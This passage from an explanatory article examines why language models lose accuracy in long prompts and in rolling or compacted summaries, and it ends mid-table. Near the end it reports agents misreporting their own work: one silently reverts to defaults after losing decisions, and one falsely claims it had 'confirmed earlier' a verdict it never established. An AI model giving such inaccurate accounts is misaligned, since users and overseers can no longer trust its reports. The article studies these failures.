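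In the last stage, they hid the filler from the model's attention, which meant it could not take weight from the evidence, but kept the position numbers as if the filler were there. Llama still lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 19.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Larger models did better with the blanks. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude's figures are hard to use because the results for two quite different tasks are identical in every cell.

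#### Hidden filler and visible filler

Liu disputes the hidden-filler result. Liu planted a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, then asked each model for the code. With the filler visible, four of the five models kept an accuracy of 0.96 or better at every length tested, up to 32,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 1.5B and up to 4,000 for the other three. When Liu hid the same filler from Qwen at 32,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to about 0.5.

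So hiding the filler hurt performance in a way that the filler itself did not. Liu's explanation is that hiding it leaves thousands of empty positions between the evidence and the question, which never happens in training. Position rescaling also gives a model unfamiliar distances, and developers usually follow it with fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, the hidden-filler experiments do not cleanly measure the effect of length.

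The evidence for the other half of Liu's title is weaker. When sentences of the same form replaced the neutral filler, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But Liu drew the subjects of these sentences at random from 51 nouns, so some sentences gave a different code for the river. A 32,000-token prompt contained about 50 such contradictions on average, and nothing in the text marked 4821 as the true code, so even a careful human reader could only have guessed.

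Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 on prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens that happened to contain no contradiction. Sentences that merely looked similar did almost no harm at those lengths. Every longer prompt contained at least one contradiction, so this test did not measure the effect of similar-looking sentences alone in longer prompts.

The experiments by Gao and by Repantis are better evidence about competition, because their questions stayed answerable. But Liu's setup resembles one common situation. For example, a lease file with three amendments may give four notice periods, and only the dates show which one is in force.

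#### Reasoning

Looking up a code is much easier than solving a problem, and Liu is careful to limit the claim to retrieval. The one comparison on MMLU with visible filler used Qwen2.5 1.5B at 4,096 tokens:

| Added text | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral filler | 57.5% |
| The same filler, hidden | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The blank spaces did by far the most harm. Thousands of consecutive spaces are unusual input for a language model, which casts doubt on whether Du and colleagues' blank-space experiments measure the effect of length, including the one with the facts next to the question. It also means that neither side has a fully neutral way to lengthen a prompt. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and none of Liu's experiments used a model above 7 billion parameters.

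In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed GSM8K problems in prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and tested nine models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. When the problem came at the very end, after 64,000 tokens of other mathematics problems and their solutions, the nine models scored between 90 and 100 per cent. Five of them also took the test without filler and scored 92 to 100 per cent, so the long prompt caused almost no loss on this reasoning task when the problem came last.

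When the problem was placed in the middle of ordinary Wikipedia and news text, the small Qwen2.5 7B lost 29 points at 32,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000. Three of the four other models tested on this version stayed within 4 points. The fourth lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens, which could be chance because each condition had only 50 problems.

Gao and colleagues also found evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. They gave two small models prompts of 131,000 tokens, of which about 26,000 were competing text and the rest random Wikipedia passages. They then removed only random passages until 47,000 tokens remained. Accuracy rose about as much as it did when they removed the same amount of competing text from a prompt with the opposite mix. By the 340-to-1 ratio, removing irrelevant text should have made little difference. Perhaps a real passage on an unrelated subject scores higher than a repeated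 sentence about grass, and so is not neutral.

In another test, accuracy also rose when the prompt was shortened but the proportion of competing text stayed the same. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because the shorter prompt also contained less competing text.

I can't confidently rule out either side, but the small models do seem to perform worse on harder tasks when the prompt is longer. Du and colleagues' use of blank and hidden filler probably exaggerates this effect.

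#### Quoting first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy that works whichever explanation is right. They asked the model to quote the relevant facts, then started a new call containing only the quotations and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, the method raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent, close to the 70.6 it reached without the essays. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two of RULER's question-answering tasks and nothing on the easier one at 128,000 tokens.

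The method depends on the first call finding everything relevant. For the lease file, the first call would extract every clause about ending the lease, word for word, and the second would answer the real question from those clauses alone. If the first call misses the definition of "the Term" on page 2, the second cannot recover it.

### Where the evidence sits

The formula for attention shares has no term for position, yet a model can find the same fact easily in one part of a prompt and struggle to find it in another. The best-known demonstration is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages and moved the passage containing the answer through the list. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lowest in between, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

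GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1 per cent of questions correctly with no passages, using only what it had learned in training. It scored lower when given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst position. On prompts that fitted both versions, the one with a 16,000-token window scored nearly the same at each answer position as the one with 4,000. The other passages were the closest search results that did not contain the answer, so the prompts were full of plausible alternatives to the right one.

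Later tests found the U-shaped pattern only some of the time. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling between 6 and 100 per cent of each window. Performance dipped for evidence in the middle of the prompt when the prompt took up less than about half of the window. In fuller windows, the advantage of the start faded and models did best with evidence at the end. This would explain why *Lost in the Middle*, with prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens, found a dip and some studies with 100,000 did not. In *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models also favoured text near the end, and they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

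A larger window might then change which part of a document the model reads worst. The lease file fills 78 per cent of a 128,000-token window, so the model would read the definitions on the first pages worst. The file fills only 10 per cent of a million-token window, where the model would read the middle worst. This assumes that the pattern holds for windows larger than any Veseli and colleagues tested.

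They also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that asked only for the underlying fact. When models got the simple question right, they answered the reasoning question correctly 72 to 82 per cent of the time, and position made much less difference. When they got the simple question wrong, the figure was 35 to 52 per cent, about what guessing gives on true-or-false questions. Position seems mainly to affect whether a model finds the fact.

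#### Position and competing text

Zhang and colleagues found that a problem's position in the prompt matters far more when the surrounding text resembles the task. When the surrounding text consisted of other solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash at 64,000 tokens solved 96 per cent of problems placed at the end and 8 per cent of those placed in the middle. The same model showed no such gap when the surrounding text was neutral.

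Newer models do much better when the filler consists of solved problems. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 all stayed within 4 points of their end-of-prompt scores at 64,000 tokens, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points where its predecessor had lost 88. But when the filler consisted of unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. Part of the difficulty is knowing which of the dozens of open questions in the prompt to answer.

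Among the five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 per cent at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the task at the end of the prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of their score in their best position. Someone asking about a lease can put the question after the document, even though they can't choose where the relevant clause appears.

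Position bias may matter less in practice when a search program supplies the text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues in which the bias had only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval settings, because position affects misleading passages as well as useful ones.

#### Why position matters at all

There are two main explanations for the dip in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the structure of the network before any training, and reports that early training makes it relatively deeper. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, traces it to the training data. Some tasks require recall from far back, which favours the start of a text, and others need only the last few lines, which favours the end. Training on both kinds of task together produced the U-shaped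 curve.

Both could be true, with training strengthening or weakening a tendency that was there from the start. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* claims that the dip is structurally inevitable, but several of Zhang and colleagues' newer models show almost no dip among solved problems. The theory describes an untrained network, and training can evidently reduce the dip a good deal.

### Short evidence

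The evidence a model needs can be very short, as when an early-termination clause is one sentence in 75,000 words. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the size of the evidence matters, using seven models and questions on biomedicine, mathematics and general knowledge. Each question came with a short, medium or long version of the evidence, placed among roughly 20,000 tokens of distracting documents. Every version contained enough to answer the question.

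On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48 per cent with the short version of the evidence, 62 with the medium and 73 with the long. GPT-4o scored 77 per cent with the short version and 98 with the long. When the prompt contained only the evidence, Gemini scored 96 per cent with either the short or the long version.

Position also mattered more when the evidence was short. Gemini's score fell from 94 per cent with short evidence at the start of the prompt to 33 per cent with it near the end. With long evidence, it fell from 84 to 65 per cent. In *HELMET*, by contrast, models did better with late text, so the better position evidently varies with the model and the task.

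The attention formula may explain the size effect. In the earlier example, one evidence token against five equal rivals received 16 per cent of the weight at 32,000 tokens. Five evidence tokens against the same rivals would together receive 49 per cent. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggest that longer evidence receives more attention because it has more relevant tokens.

Their long versions did more than add length, however. In the biomedical set, the long version included database rows that repeated the answer, which may account for part of the gain. Longer evidence also made up a larger share of the prompt, because the amount of distracting text stayed the same, a confound they acknowledge. Under either explanation, a 30-word clause is about the hardest kind of evidence to find if it appears only once, and easier to find if later sections refer back to it.

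### Chroma's test of 18 models

*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, did much to popularise the phrase "context rot", now a common name for the decline in accuracy as prompts get longer. All three work for Chroma, which sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that customers can send shorter prompts. Chroma therefore gains if people believe that long prompts work badly. However, the company published its code, and the results mostly agree with those of researchers who have no commercial interest in the question.

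Hong and colleagues ran 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on variations of the Needle in a Haystack test. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question resembled the evidence less closely, even though the better models answered the same questions well in short prompts. The formula predicts this when the evidence scores lower and the filler stays the same. The filler was not strictly neutral, because they deliberately wrote evidence on the same themes as the surrounding essays and papers.

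Next they added lookalikes, passages that resembled the evidence but didn't answer the question. For example, when the evidence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, one lookalike gave the best tip from a college professor, and another gave a classmate's tip that the writer no longer believed in. Each question had a single right answer, unlike Liu's contradictory codes. One lookalike lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the prompt.

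Two results are harder to explain, and Hong and colleagues offer no mechanism for either. All 18 models did better when they shuffled the sentences of the filler essays than when they left the essays intact. Position made no notable difference across the 11 places they tried, which contradicts much of the work above.

The most realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did clearly better with the short version. Letting the models reason first raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. People had marked the relevant parts, so the short version shows what perfect retrieval would achieve. Real retrieval software misses some relevant parts, and a fair comparison with the full history would have to count those misses.

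Models also failed in different ways when the prompt contained lookalikes. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a search for a lease clause, that wrong answer would be a false alarm.

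## How a rolling summary loses information

Splitting the lease file into short chunks avoids a long prompt, but the model can then use what it learned from earlier chunks only if the summary includes it. With a 4,096-token window, a clause on the first page affects the answer only if it remains in the summary through 38 rewrites. A larger window means fewer rewrites, and how much this helps depends on how much information each rewrite loses.

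### Four ways to lose a clause

Every call except the last turns the current summary and the next chunk into a new summary of at most B tokens, and the program then discards the old summary and the chunk. All the information is lost in this step, most obviously because of the length limit. B is 600 tokens in the lease example, so from the second chunk onwards the model reads 3,196 tokens of summary and new text and can keep less than a fifth of them. The last summary covers 38 chunks, which leaves about 16 tokens for each. With a 32,768-token window the model writes only three summaries, but the last one still has 600 tokens to cover nearly 94,000 tokens of lease. A larger window reduces the number of rewrites, but it doesn't give the last summary more room unless the user also raises the length limit.

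The model also has to guess what will matter later. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), a study of a coding agent, describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. Having the question in the prompt makes the prediction easier, but it can still be hard. In a lease, for example, the definition of "the Term" on page 2 looks like boilerplate until a clause on page 40 lets the landlord shorten it.

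Rewording can damage the facts that the model keeps. A clause allowing the landlord to end the lease on six months' notice after the third year might become "landlord's break right after year three" and then "break clause after year three", which leaves out who can end the lease.

A mistake can also stay in the summary after the program has discarded the text that would have corrected it. Later calls receive only the summary, where a line that the model misread looks the same as one it copied correctly.

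### Loss that compounds

Let r be the retention rate, the chance that a given fact survives one round of summarising. A fact in the first of n chunks has to survive n − 1 summaries, so it reaches the last call with probability r^(n−1). A fact in the last chunk needs no summary at all. If every chunk holds the same number of facts, the average over all of them is

(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) / n = (1 − r^n) / (n(1 − r))

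For the lease file, with two invented retention rates, this gives:

| Window (tokens) | Chunks | First-chunk facts kept, r = 0.97 | All facts kept, r = 0.97 | First-chunk facts kept, r = 0.90 | All facts kept, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 39 | 31% | 59% | 2% | 25% |
| 8,192 | 15 | 65% | 81% | 23% | 53% |
| 32,768 | 4 | 91% | 96% | 73% | 86% |
| 128,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

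A model that keeps 97% of the facts each time it summarises would score very well on a test with one summary. Over 39 chunks, it would lose about 40% of all the facts and more than two thirds of those from the first chunk, because facts from earlier chunks are summarised more times. Most of the benefit of a larger context window comes from increases up to 32,768 tokens.

Chunk-and-merge has no such bias against early pages. In the lease example, every fact passes through four summaries, one of its own chunk and three during merging. If each summary kept 97 per cent of the facts it received, 89 per cent would survive, compared with 59 per cent for the rolling summary.

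The formula assumes that every fact faces the same risk of being dropped in every round, whatever happened to it before. That is unlikely to be true. Suppose half the facts are so prominent that the model never drops them, and the other half have a retention rate of 0.94. The average is still 0.97, but after 38 rounds 55 per cent of first-chunk facts remain, so the formula's figure of 31 per cent is an underestimate. The formula overestimates how many facts remain if the retention rate falls as the summary fills up, since early facts enter an almost empty summary and later ones have to replace something.

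*Facts as First Class Objects* offers a rough check. Its authors worked 20 project decisions into an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each one once. Every decision departed from the usual choice, such as seven retries where a programmer would normally allow three. They then imitated a long session, in which the model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised again. With the full conversation the model got all 20 decisions right. After each round of compaction it did worse:

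| Round | Total compression | Decisions kept | Share of the previous round's decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

A constant survival rate of 77 per cent per round would leave 77, 60 and 46 per cent after the three rounds, which matches the last two results but not the first. The first round removed by far the most text but lost the least information, probably because a conversation contains a lot of padding and a summary contains very little. A test with a single round of summarising will therefore tend to overstate how well the method works. If the 77 per cent rate held for the lease file, 11 per cent of facts would survive with 39 chunks and 71 per cent with four. The measured results are averages over five runs with the same 20 decisions, so the rate for leases could be quite different.

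The model continued with the usual defaults, and its output gave no sign that anything was missing. A lease search could also fail without warning, because a summary that omits the early-termination clause looks the same as a summary of a lease without one.

Summarising the whole original afresh each time would stop the loss from compounding, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that each new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take Claude Fable 5 about 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each summary on the last one, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

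### Loss that no summary can avoid

A short summary can hold only so many facts, and if the model writes it before anyone asks a question, it has to work for any question that might follow. Tirmazi and colleagues formalised this limit as a theorem.

Suppose that Alice has a document and must send Bob a single message about it before she learns which question he will have to answer. The length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a given level is the one-way communication complexity of the problem, which computer scientists have worked out for many kinds of question. The theorem states that the shortest adequate summary has exactly this length. This is because the model that writes the summary is in Alice's position and the model that reads it is in Bob's, so any scheme that works for one pair works for the other with the same error.

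The size a summary needs therefore depends on the range of possible questions. If Alice knows that Bob will ask only whether the landlord can end the lease early, one bit is enough. Tirmazi and colleagues describe an agent that has recorded which software packages a project uses. A user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary must identify the exact set the project uses. For N packages out of U possible ones, this takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 packages out of a million. When U is very large, this is no better than storing the full list of the project's packages.

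The minimum holds however capable the reader is, but it may not be achievable in practice, because a compact encoding may exist that no language model can write or decode. The theorem covers only one compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem, but note that later rounds can only discard more information.

#### The web-address test

They then tested a real system against the theoretical minimum. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8 and triggered Anthropic's compaction service. They explained in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been in the list, and allowed any representation that would help. They then asked 200 such questions, each in a separate call with only the summary as context. Half the questions were about addresses from the list, and half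 were about other addresses from the same public dataset.

| Run | Size (kilobits) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 14.3 | 3% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Summary 2 | 13.6 | 21% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Summary 3 | 14.8 | 37% | 48% | 55.5% |
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280 | 96% | 0% | 2% |

With the summaries, the model did no better than guessing, which would give an error rate of 50 per cent. The same model made almost no mistakes with the full list in its prompt, so the errors came from the compaction.

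The summaries were about 1,800 characters long. In each, Opus 4.8 wrote that it could not store the whole list and described the list's general character instead, such as its many fake PayPal pages and many sites about Montreal and ice hockey. This description cannot show whether a particular address was in the list, because the addresses that were not in the list came from the same dataset and had the same character.

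For comparison, Tirmazi and colleagues calculated the error of a Bloom filter of the same size. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an address, a program runs it through several fixed formulas, each of which picks out a position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check an address, it looks up the same positions. If any of them is still 0, the address was never recorded. If all are 1, it probably was, although other addresses may have set those bits. The filter never misses a recorded address but sometimes raises a false alarm. With B bits and N addresses, and half the questions about addresses outside the list, its error rate is

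½ × e^(−(ln 2)² × B/N)

A 14-kilobit summary has slightly less than one bit per address, and the formula gives a Bloom filter of that size an error of about a third. Any method that never misses a recorded address must have an error of at least about a quarter. A summary that short therefore had to lose most of the list. By the same formula, a Bloom filter would need about 100 kilobits to match the 2 per cent error of the full list. That is seven times the length of the summaries and about a seventieth of the list.

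Tirmazi and colleagues stress that they tested one service, one model and one kind of question, and that a different prompt might do better. It is also unclear whether a language model could use a Bloom filter pasted into its prompt. The narrower lesson for ordinary documents is that a prose summary preserves what a text is like much better than which items it contains.

### Recall at different lengths

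In another test from *Facts as First Class Objects*, four models compressed a list of invented drug measurements and then answered questions from the summary alone. A typical fact gave the binding strength of one compound at one target, and only the exact number counted as correct. The last column below gives the calculated score for a program that copies facts word for word until it runs out of space.

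| Length of summary | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| One half | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| One fifth | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| One tenth | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| One twentieth | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

At half length, three of the four models did much worse than plain copying would have done, so lack of space was not their main problem. They seem to have described the data in prose, as Opus 4.8 did with the web addresses. Opus beat copying at half, one-fifth and one-tenth length, presumably by abbreviating.

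The paper concludes that the loss comes from storing facts as prose rather than from any particular model. This is convincing at one twentieth of the length, where hardly anything survived in any model. At half length, the gap between scores of 0 and 80 per cent suggests that the model, and perhaps the wording of the prompt, matters a great deal. The scores are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 questions per cell, so a difference of five or ten points means little.

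The paper's headline result comes from a separate run, in which Claude compressed 2,000 facts nearly 37-fold, into about 3,000 characters. It then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and replied to the other 12 that it did not have the information. The 40 per cent is hard to accept as a general figure, because 800 facts would then have fitted into 3,000 characters, at fewer than four characters each, and a value such as "47.3" takes four on its own. The other 12 replies are more useful, because they show the model admitting a gap instead of inventing a number when asked for one directly. When it had lost a project decision, it returned to defaults without saying so.

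### News and novels

Lists of measurements are close to the worst case for a summary. News stories contain more that a summary can safely drop. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, compared reading methods on three collections of documents, one of which was the set of 92 question-based collections that they also used to find the best input length. Their rolling summary took in one document at a time, so a collection of 100 documents meant about 100 rewrites. Recall here is an estimate of how much of the reference summary's content appears in the model's summary. On the 92 collections, the average recall in per cent was:

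| Model | Single prompt | Rolling summary | Chunk-and-merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 22.6 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.2 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| Command-R | 27.5 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 26.6 | 21.9 | 16.5 |

When each method's intermediate summaries were scored, the best one had clearly higher recall than the final summary, and higher recall than the single-prompt summary too. The models had included the right facts and then dropped them. In one example, a rolling summary recorded that the United States would lift its tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel and aluminium, but the final summary was about asylum seekers in Canada. In another, the question was whether a group of students had shared tips on exam stress. The answer was yes in an intermediate summary, which listed breathing exercises, walks and a meditation app, but no in the final one.

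The size of this gap is partly an artefact of selection. Using the reference answer to pick the best of about a hundred summaries inflates the score, because some summaries do better by chance. The examples show that summarising did lose information, but the gap overstates how much a perfect memory would recover.

The results do not fit the retention formula well. Chunk-and-merge rewrites each fact only a few times, while a rolling summary can rewrite it up to 99 times, so chunk-and-merge should have kept far more. It kept less for three of the four models. Pratapa and Mitamura saw its summaries grow more abstract at each level and drop names and numbers. Larger chunks, which reduce the number of merging rounds, hardly helped. Llama 3.1 8B's combined recall and precision score was 16.0 with chunks of 4,096 tokens and between 15.6 and 18.9 with chunks of 8,000 to 32,000. A few severe rewrites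 can evidently do more harm than many gentle ones, so the number of rounds alone does not determine how much is lost.

When Pratapa and Mitamura kept only the documents that contained the reference facts, the rolling summary's recall rose by 6 to 10 points in all four models. Irrelevant documents do harm by adding rounds and by leading the model to replace what is already in the summary. In a collection of short news items where many articles report the same event, the rolling summary reached 81 to 92 per cent of the single prompt's recall, compared with 37 to 82 per cent on the 92 collections above. A fact repeated in a later chunk has another chance to enter the summary, which the formula doesn't account for, but a lease normally states its early-termination clause only once.

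The main evidence for novels is an older study from 2023, in which Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write both rolling and merged summaries of 100 newly published books and paid readers to mark every confusing passage. The readers marked 840 passages in the rolling summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Part of that difference arose because the rolling summaries had more sentences, but they also had more marked passages per hundred sentences, about 22 compared with about 13. The most common fault was a person or thing that appeared without explanation, as when "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a belief system and the summary never identifies him. This occurred 7.3 times per hundred sentences in rolling summaries and 3.7 times in merged ones.

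The readers never saw the books, so they could judge whether a summary made sense but not whether it was complete or true. A fluent summary that had lost half the plot would have scored perfectly. The rolling summaries contained more detail, which some readers preferred. Larger chunks made no difference to merging, but they made Claude 2's rolling summaries considerably more coherent. Larger chunks mean fewer rewrites, so this is what one would expect if each rewrite does some damage.

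### Rewording with nothing left out

In all these tests the model was shortening a text, so they cannot show how much of the damage came from rewording and how much from the length limit. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) removed the length limit in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate texts of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back 100 times. Another model then checked how many of the original's facts remained.

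In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten translations into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion. Every version was in fluent English, and a reader without the original would have had no reason to doubt it.

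Translating text into French, German or Dutch and back did little harm, while Thai did the most. When the models only rephrased English text, with instructions to preserve the full meaning, accuracy still fell steadily over 100 rounds. In the hardest chains, which passed through several languages in each round, the factual score had fallen to between 0.05 and 0.08 by the tenth round and barely changed after that. A constant retention rate would not produce that curve either.

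Stricter instructions preserved more information, as did a temperature near zero, which makes a model choose its most likely wording every time. At that temperature, accuracy in translation through French dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed level. A rolling summary would probably benefit less, because each round adds a new chunk and the text never settles into a form that the model can repeat. Mohamed and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may drift more slowly.

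### Plans that turn into facts

Summaries also contain things that were never in the source. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the compaction prompts of 29 agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The summary mixes what happened with the summarising model's suggestions for what to do next, and the agent that reads it later cannot tell them apart.

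An automatic judge looked for a source for each of the 26,881 entries in 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on everyday tasks in simulated apps. The source could be either the apps' output or the previous summary.

| Part of the summary | Entries with no source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 67.7% |
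| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

An entry without a source can still be correct. The judge did not count the user's original instruction as a source, so an entry that correctly restated the task still went into the right-hand column. On a labelled sample, 92.2 per cent of entries with a source were correct, as were 90.6 per cent of those without. The judge also tended to miss real sources, so the percentages in the right-hand column are upper limits.

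Some of these entries misled agents. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do item to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend had not asked for. Of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, 29 went wrong at an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any app output, and 3 contradicted an app output. This does not prove that the entries caused the failures, since in another task one of three runs with the same faulty entry succeeded.

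Errors did not build up over successive summaries. About a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5 per cent were still there three summaries later. Every summary had about four of them because the model kept writing new ones, so a single careful check at the start would achieve little.

### Repairs

#### Keeping facts outside the summary

The most direct fix is to stop rewriting facts that must stay exact. *Facts as First Class Objects* stores each measurement as a database record under its subject and type, and the model looks up the record to answer a question. Compaction then had no effect, and accuracy was 100 per cent in every test above. Accuracy fell to 80 per cent when questions used unusual phrasing, because the lookup failed. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which facts to record. That suits a drug database, or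 a lease file when the questions are known, but not open-ended reading.

#### Checking entries against their source

Min and Chen's repair removes summary entries that have no source. After each compaction, a program splits the summary into entries, finds the most relevant passages in the history, and uses a small judging model to estimate the probability that each entry's information came from those passages or from the previous summary. It deletes entries below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent receives the shortened summary, which also carries over into the next round.

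They ran each task three times and counted the share that the agent solved every time:

| Test and model | No compaction | Ordinary summaries | Summaries after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

On AppWorld, checking recovered about two fifths of the loss with MiniMax-M3 and three fifths with GPT-5.6 Luna. The gain in the last row is two tasks out of 95, and average success there fell slightly. The check cost less than a fifth of a cent per task, and the agent and summariser together used 1 to 8 per cent fewer tokens than they did with ordinary summaries.

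When the model that wrote the summary also judged it, results were worse than with no checking in three of the four settings. That model was also less consistent than the separate judge. When Min and Chen repeated the same request, it gave different answers on 8.6 per cent of entries, compared with 2.1 per cent for the separate judge.

This repair can delete invented entries, but it cannot restore facts that the summary left out. It also treats the previous summary as a source, so an error that the judge misses once will look well supported from then on. A program reading the lease file could run the same check on every new summary before discarding the chunk, but Min and Chen tested it only on agents, whose original instruction stayed visible throughout.

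#### Marking earlier statements as unverified

A simpler idea is to tell the model what kind of text it is reading. Woolford and Suzuki tested this on one session of a coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B. The agent's task was to fix the stray line breaks that appeared when a user copied text out of a program. It had worked out that an extension could intercept the program's copy function and decided to build one. After its context filled up and was compacted into a summary, it told the user that no extension could do this.

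Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction, varying only what replaced the history. They counted how often the agent then built what it had planned.

| What the agent had after the restart | Kept its plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| Its own earlier messages word for word, with notes on their status | 24 of 35 |
| The same messages without the notes | 20 of 35 |
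| The messages and notes, but no access to its earlier private reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A shortened digest made by a program | 12 of 35 |

The notes listed the kinds of content that were missing and how to look them up, and included an instruction to distinguish earlier claims from evidence. Removing them lowered the success rate from 69 to 57 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance with 35 runs in each group. The evidence for keeping the agent's own words is stronger. When they were kept, the agent stuck to its plan in 57 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the summary and the digest together, even though it had stated the decision in private reasoning that it could no longer access.

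The model-written summaries show why status might matter. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that an extension could not intercept the copy function, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then adopted this verdict as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that an extension could not intercept it. Agents did question other claims in the summaries, nearly always ones they could settle with a quick test. But the verdict in the summary was not clearly linked to whether a Qwen agent kept its plan, and several agents overturned a strongly negative verdict.

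The difference was much larger with GPT-6.1 Terra as the agent, which kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with its earlier messages and in none of 20 with a summary. Woolford and Suzuki designed the method that did best, but they registered their tests in advance and used scorers who did not know which method had produced which run. The larger limitation is that all the results come from a single session, chosen because compaction had gone wrong in it.

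The notes changed what the agents searched for. With the notes, 8 of 37 searches of the old history were for earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without them. Six of those eight searches returned the plan, and five of the six agents then implemented it.

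## When chunks with summaries beat one long prompt, and when they lose

With a larger window, the model rewrites its summary fewer times, so more facts survive, but each call contains more text, and models read long prompts less accurately. The best window has the smallest combined loss from these two effects, and it may be neither the smallest nor the largest available.

### The two losses together

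A fact from the lease file reaches the answer only if the model reads it correctly and then keeps it through every later summary. If these two events are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities. The retention formula gives the second probability, assuming the model keeps 97 per cent of facts in each round. The reading accuracies below are invented, although Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar drop beyond 32,000 tokens in the RULER tests.

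| Window (tokens) | Calls | Facts kept | Facts read correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 39 | 59% | 95% | 56% |
| 8,192 | 15 | 81% | 94% | 77% |
| 32,768 | 4 | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| 128,000 | 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The last column uses unrounded retention figures. Reading the lease in four chunks beats reading it whole by 14 points and reading it in 39 small chunks by 28 points.

The best window moves if either assumption changes. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the other as it was.

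| What changes | 4,096 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
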